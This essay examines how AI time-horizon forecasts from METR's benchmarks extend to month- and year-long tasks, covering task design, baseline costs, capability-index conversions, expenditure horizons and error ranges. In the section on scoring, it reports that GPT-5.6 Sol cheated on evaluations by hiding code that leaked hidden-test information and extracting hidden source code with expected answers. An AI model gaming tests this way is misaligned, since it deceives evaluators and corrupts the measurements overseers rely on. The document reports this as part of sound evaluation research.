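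Someone also has to decide how to divide a long task into pieces. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a post that doubts the extrapolation to a month, argues that the time a task takes is generally a poor description of its difficulty. One of its examples is Claude Shannon's work founding information theory, which took him about five years. To divide that work into weekly assignments in advance, a manager would have needed to know much of the theory already. Most software projects are far more predictable, but choosing a customer record that will still work in the eighth piece is a small version of the same problem.

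### Evidence from other kinds of work

A long project usually also requires more than one kind of work, and AI systems' horizons vary widely between kinds. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for science questions, competition maths and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter, a difference of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings.

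Computer use was hard for reasons that had little to do with length. OSWorld, the paper introducing one of these benchmarks, reports that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. People hardly think about clicking, so it adds almost nothing to the time a task takes them. If the billing project requires an hour of work in another company's web interface, a system that can handle the other 166 hours could still fail there.

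Time horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, but were roughly two years behind. A constant gap delays a milestone without changing the slope of the trend. Self-driving horizons were growing much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. These data end in early 2025, so the gaps may have changed considerably since.

For some kinds of work, human time hardly predicts success. Nguyen and Fithian report that Mertens and colleagues found this in 2026 across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR had already found a related problem with questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR didn't claim such a horizon, because a longer video doesn't necessarily make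 a question harder. Video length is also a poor stand-in for human time, since a person can skip to the relevant part.

As the video example shows, a flat success curve can turn a modest improvement into a much longer horizon. If a better model raised the success rate on the longer videos from 67% to 77% and improved equally on the others, its extrapolated horizon would be about twelve times as long. With the slope of 0.8 from METR's software tasks, the same improvement in the odds of success would not quite double the horizon. If success on month-long tasks depends as weakly on length as it does in the video example, a reported horizon could rise from one month to one year with the next release, and the increase could mean very little.

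Some of the problem remains even within software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why price didn't predict success.

### Success rates inside AI companies

Real work at AI companies is a more direct test, because the tasks come with their usual context and ambiguity. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that take humans two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. Both rates were much lower in March, but the agents also did worse on the longer tasks then. The time a task takes humans therefore predicts success on this work, at least up to eight hours.

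The kind of task mattered more than its length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs but only 25% when they wrote software for running finished models. In terms of odds, that gap is about five times as large as the October gap between the two length groups. Part of it may come from length, since monitoring a run could be a shorter job. Even so, two projects of the same length could differ by several doublings in difficulty because one is mostly monitoring and the other mostly building.

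In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam infers from such data that benchmarks hugely overstate how long a task AI can handle in practice. He estimates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes on Google's. The corresponding benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, or 5.0 and 5.4 doublings. If that gap stayed constant, AI would need about five more doublings to reach a given milestone on real work than on METR's scale.

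The two figures behind the factor of 33 are less comparable than they seem. Naam gets the benchmark figure, nearly nine hours, by converting scores on Epoch's capabilities index into 80% horizons. The longest value on the version of METR's chart he uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Newer models are probably better than Mythos Preview, so 15 may be too low, but the increase from 15 to 33 depends on a conversion that nobody has checked at that level.

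Familiarity could also explain much of the gap. METR times newcomers, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If the hours in OpenAI's data are those its own researchers would need, a similar ratio would leave only a factor of about 2 to 7 to explain. Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold and concludes that it isn't enough to explain the gap.

The gap is also smaller at 50% success. The October rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about a seventh of the 16 hours in the running example, so the gap is 2.8 doublings instead of five. Real work seems to flatten the success curve, because some short tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an unclear request. This lowers the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. Naam adjusted OpenAI's numbers for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, but the size of that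 adjustment is uncertain.

Comparing one month with another is harder still, because researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they give to agents as the models improved, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A researcher who gave agents only routine three-hour jobs in March may have given them much harder ones by October. The success rate would then understate the agents' progress. If researchers instead learned which jobs agents do well and kept the rest for themselves, the rate would overstate it. To tell which happened, OpenAI would have to run old and new agents on the same set of tasks.

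Results also depend on what counts as success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar describes the November figures as tasks completed without intervention, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series. An agent that asks one good question halfway through an eight-hour job may be very useful, but it wouldn't meet the no-intervention standard. Kwa's question about feedback also arises here, at task lengths for which companies already have data.

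Naam's evidence is strong enough to show that METR's 16-hour horizon does not mean 16 hours of ordinary work inside an AI company. It is a much weaker basis for correcting a month-long horizon, because OpenAI reported rates only for tasks of up to eight hours.

### Whether any scale has equal steps

The most general objection, made by Lewis (2026) in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, is that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, an extra hour of time horizon or an extra point on a benchmark isn't always the same increase in capability. Even a perfect set of month-long tasks wouldn't answer this objection.

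Lewis's best example is the step from Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours, to Opus 4.6, which has one of 12 hours. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this 7.1-hour increase would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

A logarithmic scale avoids this absurd result, since the step becomes 1.3 doublings out of many. But the forecast then depends on the choice of scale. Opus 4.6 would be 22 releases away from a work-month if each new release added 7.1 hours, but three releases away if each multiplied the horizon by the same factor as the last one did.

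Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may have more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs grows roughly exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Someone might answer a multiplication question in a second and need weeks with textbooks to answer a doctoral exam question, but the exam question isn't a million times harder in any useful sense. Steady improvement in AI would then look like exponential growth when METR measured it in human hours.

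A forecaster can accept most of this. The claim that AI systems will complete half of all one-month tasks by a certain date doesn't require equal steps on the chart to be equal steps in capability, because the date is the same whether the chart shows hours, doublings or something else. The forecaster only needs a scale on which the trend stays straight long enough to extend it. The logarithm of human time has worked fairly well for six years, and Lewis agrees that this fit is an empirical finding. The fit is a good reason to use the logarithm for the next doubling or two, but a weaker reason to use it for the seventh.

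Lewis also raises a more specific problem that could affect the measured slope. METR's shortest tasks are single steps, while HCAST tasks chain many steps together. A small gain in per-step reliability raises the success rate much more on a chain. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and at 98% per step it does so 67% of the time. So a model that improves at a constant rate could appear to speed up when it moves from single steps to longer tasks. Lewis thinks this might explain some of the acceleration in 2024.

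That explanation is unproven, and reasoning models are an obvious alternative. But if METR adds month-long tasks to its suite, the change in tasks could again shift the measured trend, in either direction, where the new tasks begin. To distinguish a change in the models from a change in the tasks, METR would need old and new tasks of the same length, and enough models that solve some of each.

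## Building longer tasks, and what can stand in for them

METR could settle many of these questions by giving people and AI systems a few dozen month-long tasks. But such tasks are hard to build, and timing people on them is so expensive and slow that a task may be too easy for new models by the time it is ready. Forecasters therefore use substitutes, which are cheaper but require their own assumptions.

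### What a long task requires

A long task is easy to specify only if someone has already made the difficult decisions. Cotra mentions AI agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a giant game, each of which would take a person many weeks or months. A task designer who wants a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run, can use the published standard for the language as the specification and test the result on thousands of existing programs. The billing system from the last section has neither a published standard nor existing programs to test it on, so to turn it into a task, METR would have to invent a company, give it customer records with believable mistakes, and write down what each department wants.

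A suite of long tasks is therefore likely to contain too many well-specified projects, such as compilers, and too few ordinary ones, such as billing systems. In Cotra's examples, the agents did better than expected from their measured time horizons, though not perfectly. If well-specified tasks are easier than other tasks of the same length, a horizon measured on them will overstate the horizon for ordinary projects.

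The task also needs an environment, meaning the computer, software and data that a person or an AI system works with. In January 2026 METR moved its tasks from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework built by the UK's AI Security Institute. METR ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect. Much of the difference is noise between runs, but GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, scored significantly better in Vivaria. The environment matters more on a month-long task, because it has to keep running for days and preserve the agent's notes and half-finished work.

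Scoring is even harder, partly because models can cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

A longer task gives a model more opportunities to find such a shortcut. If the chance of finding one were 1% for each hour the task would take a human, the model would find one on about 8% of eight-hour tasks and 81% of work-month tasks. METR could remove one opportunity by scoring nothing until the end, but people working on a month-long project can normally test it as they go.

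In a passage Witkin quotes, METR says that automatic scoring constrains the format of solutions and makes tasks less open-ended. This matters little for a one-hour bug fix. But a month-long project involves many choices with no single right answer, and a scorer strict enough to prevent cheating may also reject good work that its designers didn't expect.

Mistakes in a task often show up only after people and models have tried it. METR removed or redefined about a third of the original tasks in its January 2026 update. Redefining a task can require timing people on it again. At $150 an hour, four attempts at a one-hour task cost $600, which METR can afford to repeat, but four attempts at a work-month task cost $100,000.

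### The cost of people's time

METR's 2025 paper already required 2,529 hours of baselines for its task suite. Having four people each spend a work-month on one task would take 668 hours, about a quarter of that total. Four attempts at a single work-year task would take 8,000 hours, more than three times the total.

A rate of $150 an hour is reasonable for this work. METR's best-paid baseliners earned $100 an hour, and the bonus for success added about half as much again. At that rate, people's time would cost:

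| Human time per task | Four attempts | Eight attempts | Thirty tasks with eight attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $4,800 | $9,600 | $288,000 |
| 32 hours | $19,200 | $38,400 | $1.2 million |
| 167 hours (work-month) | $100,200 | $200,400 | $6 million |
| 2,000 hours (work-year) | $1.2 million | $2.4 million | $72 million |

The table has a column for eight attempts because about half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so METR would need about eight to get four successes. The table assumes that failed attempts last as long as successful ones. Attempts that people abandon early would cost less, but the success rate on month-long tasks would probably be well below half, so METR would need more attempts.

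METR can save most of this money by timing fewer people on each task. For a given budget, it is better to time one person on each of 24 tasks than four people on each of six. A single successful attempt typically differs from a task's average time by a factor of about 2.3, but these errors partly cancel across tasks, and six tasks provide little information about a model however precisely METR knows their lengths. The disadvantage is that when the only person on a task fails, METR learns at most that the task takes longer than they spent on it.

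Long tasks improve the measurements. TH1.1 has 17 more tasks of at least eight hours than the old suite. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon with the old suite and 2.3 times with TH1.1, which removes almost one doubling of uncertainty. Adding another 17 tasks that each take a work-month would cost about $1.7 million, assuming four human attempts at each task and no failures.

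The AI runs cost less than the people, but METR has to pay for them again with every new model. In an experiment described at the end of this section, METR let AI agents spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and other costs. At that limit, six runs on each of 30 tasks would cost up to $1.8 million per model. The limit isn't extravagant for long projects. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000.

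Money also can't guarantee that people finish. Few skilled engineers would leave their jobs for a year to work on a test problem whose result nobody will use. If one in twenty quit each month, 46% would be gone by the end of the year. Those who stayed would also have to do the work themselves rather than give it to AI, or the recorded time would no longer measure how long the task takes a person. That rule is much harder to enforce for a year than for an afternoon.

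### Starting before the models get there

Time horizons keep growing while people complete the baselines. On METR's old suite, the horizons of models released since 2024 doubled every 109 days. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold during a full-time baseline that lasts 12 months. With the 89-day doubling time from TH1.1, they grow 17-fold.

This makes it important to start early. In the running example, suppose METR begins timing people on work-year tasks when the best model has a 16-hour horizon. By the time they finish, the best model's horizon will be about 160 hours, close to a work-month. The new tasks will still be well beyond it, so they can set an upper limit on its ability. If METR instead waits until the best model has a work-month horizon, the best horizon will be about 1,700 hours when the first results arrive, and the new tasks will already be nearly saturated.

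Part-time baseliners would take far longer. Someone working ten hours a week would need almost four months for a work-month task, a little longer than the time horizon takes to double, and nearly four years for a work-year task.

Splitting the task among several people would shorten the wait, but it would also change what METR measures. Four engineers might finish a work-year project in three or four months, but they would spend some of that time coordinating, and each would have to remember only part of the project. Their total hours would therefore be a poor measure of how long the work takes one person, though a reasonable measure of what it costs a company.

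Building and checking tasks also takes time. METR added 73 HCAST tasks to the suite in January 2026, ten months after the original paper. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow almost sevenfold in that time.

Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March 2026 that her colleagues might struggle to create new software tasks that resemble the existing ones and can measure agents' true time horizons. METR could more easily build long tasks of a different kind, such as compilers with ready-made tests, but a trend is hard to interpret if the kind of task changes partway through.

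This already happened on a small scale with TH1.1. METR had no rigid criteria for choosing the new tasks, so it thinks they probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that this slightly changed the measured trend. METR accepts the change because it considers the new suite an improvement. The effect could be much larger when the new tasks are ten times as long as the old ones.

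### TH2 and the judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added the longer TH2 tasks and tested models on open-ended work that no program can score.

According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the human times for the TH2 tasks are based at least partly on estimates. This was probably unavoidable, since the next few models could have appeared before anyone finished timing people on the tasks. A forecaster who starts from a TH2 horizon is therefore relying on someone's judgement of how long the work would take.

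METR found that AI capabilities were still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check. This is evidence that the earlier trend was not about to stop at the longest tasks in the old suite, but it is weaker evidence that a doubling at TH2 lengths means the same as a doubling from one hour to two.

A useful check is whether models still do worse as TH2 tasks get longer. Suppose a model solves 50% of the tasks estimated at 20 hours and 48% of those estimated at 100 hours. Either the extra 80 hours add almost no difficulty, or the estimates don't distinguish longer tasks from shorter ones. In both cases, a small improvement would move the model's 50% horizon by several doublings, as in the video example from the last section. A month before METR's update, Nguyen and Fithian recommended reading time horizons with diagnostic plots like this, especially when a benchmark grows to include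 longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues included an appendix of diagnostics with their results.

The judgment tasks test a part of long projects that automatic scoring leaves out. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did this worse than people.

However, the models are improving at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" in METR's grading, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can meet METR's bar even if its staff would not want to use it.

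These grades can't be extrapolated like a time horizon. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year gives no basis for predicting how long the move from "borderline above" to "useful" will take, because nobody knows how large either step is. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor has welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations but says much more work is needed.

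METR could measure a model's horizon on such work by comparing the quality of its output with that of work people did in different amounts of time. It might ask ten researchers to spend two hours each on an evaluation design, ten others two days, and ten more two weeks. If graders who didn't know which designs were the model's rated them about as highly as the two-day ones, the model's horizon on this kind of work would be about 16 hours. The human designs would take 980 hours and cost about $147,000. Extending the comparison to two months would again be expensive, and the graders might not be able to tell two weeks of work from two months.

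Models' judgment may also improve at a different rate from their coding. Companies can use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the answer immediately, but this is harder for choosing a research direction, where it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Forecasting month-long projects from TH2's checkable tasks alone means assuming that judgment will improve as fast as coding or that the projects won't need much of it.

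### Asking experts

The cheapest substitute for a baseline is an expert's estimate. Having an expert spend an hour reading a work-month task and estimating its length costs $150, while four baseline attempts at the task cost about 700 times as much. METR already relies on such estimates for most of its tasks of eight hours or more.

Averaging several experts' estimates reduces only the errors they don't share. If each expert is typically wrong by a factor of two, in either direction, the geometric mean of four independent estimates is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4. But if all the experts overlook the same difficulty, adding more estimates won't correct the error. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, but it isn't clear that experts make the same mistake when they estimate how long a stranger would need.

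METR could measure this bias by asking experts to estimate tasks that people have already completed, without telling them how long the tasks took. If the experts guess six hours on average for tasks that took eight, METR can multiply their other estimates by 1.33. This correction is sensible for a 12-hour task, but for a 167-hour task it assumes that experts underestimate a month of work by the same factor as a day of work, which is the kind of assumption METR wants long tasks to test.

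The timing of the experts' estimates also matters. If the experts already know that a model finished a task in an afternoon, they may decide that it was easier than it looked. Their estimates for longer tasks would then shrink as models got better at them, and the measured horizon would grow too slowly. Collecting the estimates before any model attempts the task avoids this and takes no extra work.

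### Using records of past projects

Companies and volunteers have already completed many month-long and year-long projects. Using their records would save METR the cost and time of running new ones.

One good example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR estimated the human effort behind it. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps, for a total speedup of 33-fold. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup.

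A 33-fold speedup amounts to about 350 successive improvements of 1%. If each took 16 hours, the volunteers spent about 5,600 hours, or nearly three work-years. The true figure may be quite different, since early improvements to such a program are usually easier to find than later ones. But METR could not realistically commission a test with this much human work on a single problem.

The interviews also showed why written records can mislead. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and a list of the 82 successful steps leaves that time out. Anyone estimating the effort from the list alone would have to guess how many failures preceded each success. The 16-hour estimate is based on two people's memories and a model's guess. These agree, but they are rather weak evidence, and METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

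Company records have the opposite problem. If the billing project ran from 1 March to 30 April, its dates suggest two work-months, but the engineer may have spent a third of that time on other projects and another week waiting for the finance team. Timesheets would help, but many companies don't keep them for individual projects.

A past project also has to be one that the model can't look up or remember. The speedrun's code is public, so a model asked to repeat the first 50 steps might remember them. METR avoided most of this problem by starting its agents from the March 2026 record and asking them to improve on it. That tests new work, but only a small addition to the project. Nobody has shown that a model that can make the next 1% improvement could have done the three work-years that came before it.

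Many volunteers worked in parallel and built on each other's results, so their total time isn't the length of one task in METR's sense. Records of projects completed by a single person come closest to what METR needs. These records are much rarer for projects that take a work-year than for those that take a work-month, because companies seldom leave large projects to one engineer.

### Converting a capability index into hours

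A forecaster can estimate a model's time horizon without long tasks by measuring its general ability and converting that into a time horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index can rank models that have saturated METR's suite, because it draws on many benchmarks. Naam's rule of thumb is that about five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours on the version of METR's chart that Naam uses. If a newer model scores $\Delta$ points higher on the index, the rule gives it an 80% horizon of

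$$h_{80} = 4 \times 2^{\Delta/5} \text{ hours}$$

A model five points above Mythos Preview would have a horizon of eight hours. It would have to score about 27 points higher to reach a work-month at 80% success.

The results depend heavily on the number five:

| Points above Mythos Preview | Horizon at 4 points per doubling | At 5 points | At 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 hours | 8 hours | 7.1 hours |
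| 10 | 23 hours | 16 hours | 13 hours |
| 27 | 430 hours | 169 hours | 91 hours |

Whether a doubling takes four points or six hardly matters for a model just above Mythos Preview, but for a model 27 points above it, the two assumptions give time horizons that differ by a factor of almost five. So the rule works reasonably well for filling in a missing measurement for the next model or two, but much less well for predicting when AI systems will reach a time horizon of one month.

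Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, applied this approach to AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, and estimated that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam's conversion gives an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours, about a quarter of Todd's figure. If Todd's figure refers to 50% success, the two estimates roughly agree, because 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as 80% ones. If it refers to 80% success, the estimates differ by about two doublings for roughly the same generation of models.

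Index scores and METR's horizons have risen together very regularly, but that is little reason to trust the conversion, because they would do so even if the hours were wrong. As the last section explained, Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's published horizons follow a model's underlying ability almost exactly. The index also measures ability, so it should agree with METR's horizons whether or not a doubling of human time always means the same increase in difficulty. Their agreement suggests that both measures rank models sensibly, but it doesn't show that a model with a converted horizon of 167 hours would complete month-long tasks.

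The link is itself an extrapolation. Forecasters fitted it to models whose 80% horizons range from a few seconds to four hours. No model has both an index score and a measured horizon of a work-month, so the link can't be checked at that length. Suppose that beyond a day, each doubling of the time a task takes humans required ten more index points instead of five. Scores would keep rising as before, and the converted horizon would still double every five points, with no sign that anything had changed.

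The index is built from other benchmarks, and a model can score well on many short tests without being able to manage a long project. Hong tested six models on real work at Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. This is consistent with the index, which ranks models but doesn't measure whether they can do a job. It does suggest that forecasters should be wary of assuming that a model with a high score can do an employee's work for a month.

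### Counting dollars instead of hours

METR has also proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that doesn't require anyone to finish a long task. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents give better value below that budget and people above it. The Decoder explains that METR based the idea on a pattern from earlier tests, in which agents solved cheap, simple problems faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew.

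METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun. At $150 an hour, 16 hours of work per 1% speedup comes to about $2,500. If $g(B)$ is the percentage speedup that an agent achieves with a budget of $B$ dollars, its expenditure horizon $B^*$ satisfies

$$g(B^*) = \frac{B^*}{2500}$$

Six models started from the March 2026 record and could spend up to $10,000 per run, including compute for their experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but careful checks showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

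The $3,300 figure must be for Opus 4.8, because a person would achieve about 1.3% for that money, which is more than GPT-5.5 achieved in total. Opus 4.8 therefore gained about 1.3% from its first $3,300 and at most about another 0.2% from whatever it spent after that. A person would be expected to achieve 4% with the full $10,000.

The ideas were also mixed in quality. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of them could in principle go into the project, but many weren't very original. He praised one clever low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5.

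This measure is attractive for forecasting long projects because it shows whether an agent keeps making progress as the work goes on. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of a person's time, about $25,000 pays for a work-month, and $300,000 pays for a work-year. METR could raise the agents' budgets to those amounts without timing anyone for a year, as long as it knew what people achieve with the same money. But an expenditure horizon worth 22 hours of labour isn't a time horizon of 22 hours, because it compares costs on a single problem where partial progress counts, while a time horizon is based on success rates across many tasks that a model either completes or doesn't.

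The method also assumes that people's progress costs the same at every stage. If the 16 hours is an average over the whole speedrun, it probably understates what the next 1% would cost people now that the easy improvements are gone. The agents had to start at this harder stage, so the comparison would be unfair to them. If the next 1% costs people $5,000, a person would need $7,500 to match Opus 4.8's total gain of 1.5%, and the model's horizon would be between $6,600 and $7,500, about twice METR's estimate. Errors in the human cost therefore affect this estimate about as much as errors in human times affect a time horizon.

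The expenditure horizon suits research and optimisation, where each improvement is useful even if no more follow. It suits many other long projects less well, because their progress can't be scored in 1% steps. A company wouldn't pay half price for a half-finished billing system, for example, because the system couldn't charge half the customers correctly.

Because the measure is in dollars, cheaper AI could raise it without any improvement in ability, though the effect would be small in this experiment. If running Opus 4.8 and its experiments cost half as much, its horizon would rise from $3,300 to at most $3,750, which is what people would charge for the same 1.5%. To get much beyond that, a model would have to keep finding improvements after spending the first few thousand dollars. The six models tested weren't the newest, and The Decoder notes that the latest generation could change the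 results.

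## Turning the errors into a range of dates

In the running example, the doubling time is 3.6 months, so AI systems go from a time horizon of 16 hours to a work-month in 12 months and to a work-year in 25 months. This doubling time is halfway between METR's figures for models released since 2024 (89 days, or 2.9 months) and since 2023 (131 days, or 4.3 months). The starting point, the threshold, the doubling time and the shape of the trend could all be wrong, and some of these errors would shift the dates far more than others.

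### How far each error moves the date

The wait is the number of doublings $n$ multiplied by the doubling time $D$. If the true starting horizon is shorter than the forecaster thinks by a factor of $k$, AI systems need another $\log_2 k$ doublings, and the wait grows by

$$\Delta W = D\,\log_2 k$$

Setting the threshold too short by a factor of $k$ has the same effect. A factor of two moves the date 3.6 months later, whether the threshold is a work-month or a work-year.

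If each doubling takes a month longer than expected, AI systems reach the work-month 3.4 months late and the work-year 7 months late.

Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings below one month. At 218 days per doubling, reaching one month would take 4.8 years. It would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years longer if the doubling time were twice as long.

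In the running example, changing one input at a time gives these waits:

| Change | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 25 months |
| Start at 8.5 hours | 15 months | 28 months |
| Start at 55 hours | 6 months | 19 months |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 11 months | 19 months |

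The two alternative starting points are the ends of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview. Moving from one to the other shifts both dates by just under ten months. Using the seven-month doubling time from METR's original trend delays the work-month date by a year and the work-year date by two years.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the forecast date for a work-month horizon hardly changes. But any number of doublings would then fit within 36 months, so horizons would pass every finite length by the end of that period. Kwa and colleagues argue that something like this has to happen if AI systems ever match human experts on tasks of any length, because such a system would have an infinite time horizon. A forecaster can't tell from their argument when doublings will start to get shorter.

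The errors from earlier sections convert in the same way. Each row shows what happens to the date when a forecaster makes the change on the left:

| Change | Doublings | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Require 80% success instead of 50% | 2.0 to 2.6 | 7 to 9 months later |
| Count a month as 720 hours instead of 167 | 2.1 | 8 months later |
| Mean a month of work by engineers who know the code | 2.3 to 4.2 | 8 to 15 months later |
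| Include failed attempts in the human times | 0.36 to 0.56 | 1 to 2 months earlier |
| Fit a different success curve to a recent model | Up to 0.6 | Up to 2 months later |
| Count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success instead of failure | At least 4.6 | At least 16 months earlier |

Disagreements about what "a month" means shift the forecast date much more than most of the technical disputes about METR's analysis. A forecaster who knows the direction of an error should also correct the estimate for it, because widening the range in both directions alone would leave the middle in the wrong place.

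The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update includes two such changes. The group shortened its doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Daniel Kokotajlo cut his threshold for an Automated Coder from three years to one. From an 80% time horizon of 3.2 hours, three work-years are 10.9 doublings away, or 60 months at the old pace. The lower threshold alone moves the date 9 months earlier, the faster pace alone about 14, and both together about 20. Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The match is partly luck, since the group's model doesn't assume steady doublings, but it suggests that these two inputs can explain a shift of that size.

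### Combining the start and the doubling time

To get a range instead of a list of alternatives, a forecaster needs a typical size for each error, usually the standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them are smaller than one standard deviation.

METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is 2.7 doublings. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation of the start is 0.69 doublings. For the doubling time, the example assumes a standard deviation of 0.8 months. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the wait is approximately

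$$\sigma_W = \sqrt{(D\,\sigma_n)^2 + (n\,\sigma_D)^2}$$

where $\sigma_n$ and $\sigma_D$ are the standard deviations of the start and of the doubling time. This gives:

| | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| Error from the start | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Error from the doubling time | 2.7 months | 5.6 months |
| Combined standard deviation | 3.7 months | 6.1 months |
| Range with 80% probability | 7 to 17 months | 17 to 33 months |

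The two errors contribute about equally to the uncertainty in the work-month date, but nearly all the uncertainty in the work-year date comes from the doubling time. If METR measured today's best model perfectly, the standard deviation of the work-year date would fall only from 6.1 months to 5.6. Longer tasks would therefore improve forecasts of month-long work more than forecasts of year-long work, unless they also improved the estimate of the doubling time.

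The standard deviation of 0.8 months is a judgement. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, implies a standard deviation of less than half a month. The larger figure is wide enough to cover the difference between the two recent fitting windows, but not the long-run trend of 196 days, or 6.4 months. That trend is 3.5 standard deviations from the central estimate, so the calculation gives a doubling time that long or longer a chance of about one in 5,000. Few people who have looked at METR's chart would put the chance of growth returning to its earlier pace that low.

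Treating a return to the old pace as a separate possibility is better than widening the bell curve, which would also give more weight to absurdly short doubling times. A forecaster might give that possibility a 20% chance, with a wait of 45 months until AI reaches a time horizon of one work-year, and use the range of 17 to 33 months for the other 80%.

### Why the two errors are not independent

A forecast usually starts from the newest model's horizon, which also affects the slope of the fitted trend. If METR overestimates that horizon, the forecast starts too high and the trend looks too steep. Both errors make the predicted date too early.

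The effect is largest when the trend is drawn through just two models. Suppose the models came out 18 months apart and the measured horizon doubled five times between them, to 16 hours. The doubling time is then 3.6 months. If the newer model's true horizon is only 8 hours, there were only four doublings, at 4.5 months each, and the wait for a work-year horizon is 36 months instead of 25. Starting from 8 hours instead of 16 would by itself add less than 4 months, and the slower doubling adds the rest.

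A trend fitted to a dozen models depends much less on the newest model's horizon, and errors that all the models share don't change its slope. Kwa and colleagues say the errors in individual horizons are largely shared, which is why they trust the slope more than any single model's horizon.

The correlation is therefore somewhere between none and complete. If it is complete, the two errors add up, and the standard deviations rise to 5.2 months for the work-month and 8.1 months for the work-year.

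A forecaster with access to METR's data can bootstrap it, refitting the trend to every new sample, instead of guessing the correlation between the newest model's horizon and the trend's slope. Whatever raises that horizon in a sample also steepens the fitted line, so the spread of crossing dates already includes the correlation.

### What the calculation leaves out

Resampling can't reveal an error that METR's data don't contain. If each doubling of human time beyond 30 hours added twice as much difficulty as each doubling below it, AI time horizons would take 21 months to reach a work-month and 47 months to reach a work-year. Both figures are outside the 80% ranges above.

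The range also omits differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks stays 2.8 doublings behind the horizon on METR's tasks, AI systems will reach a work-month on that research ten months later than on METR's tasks. Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening every month. If so, adding ten months isn't enough, because the doubling time is also longer for real work.

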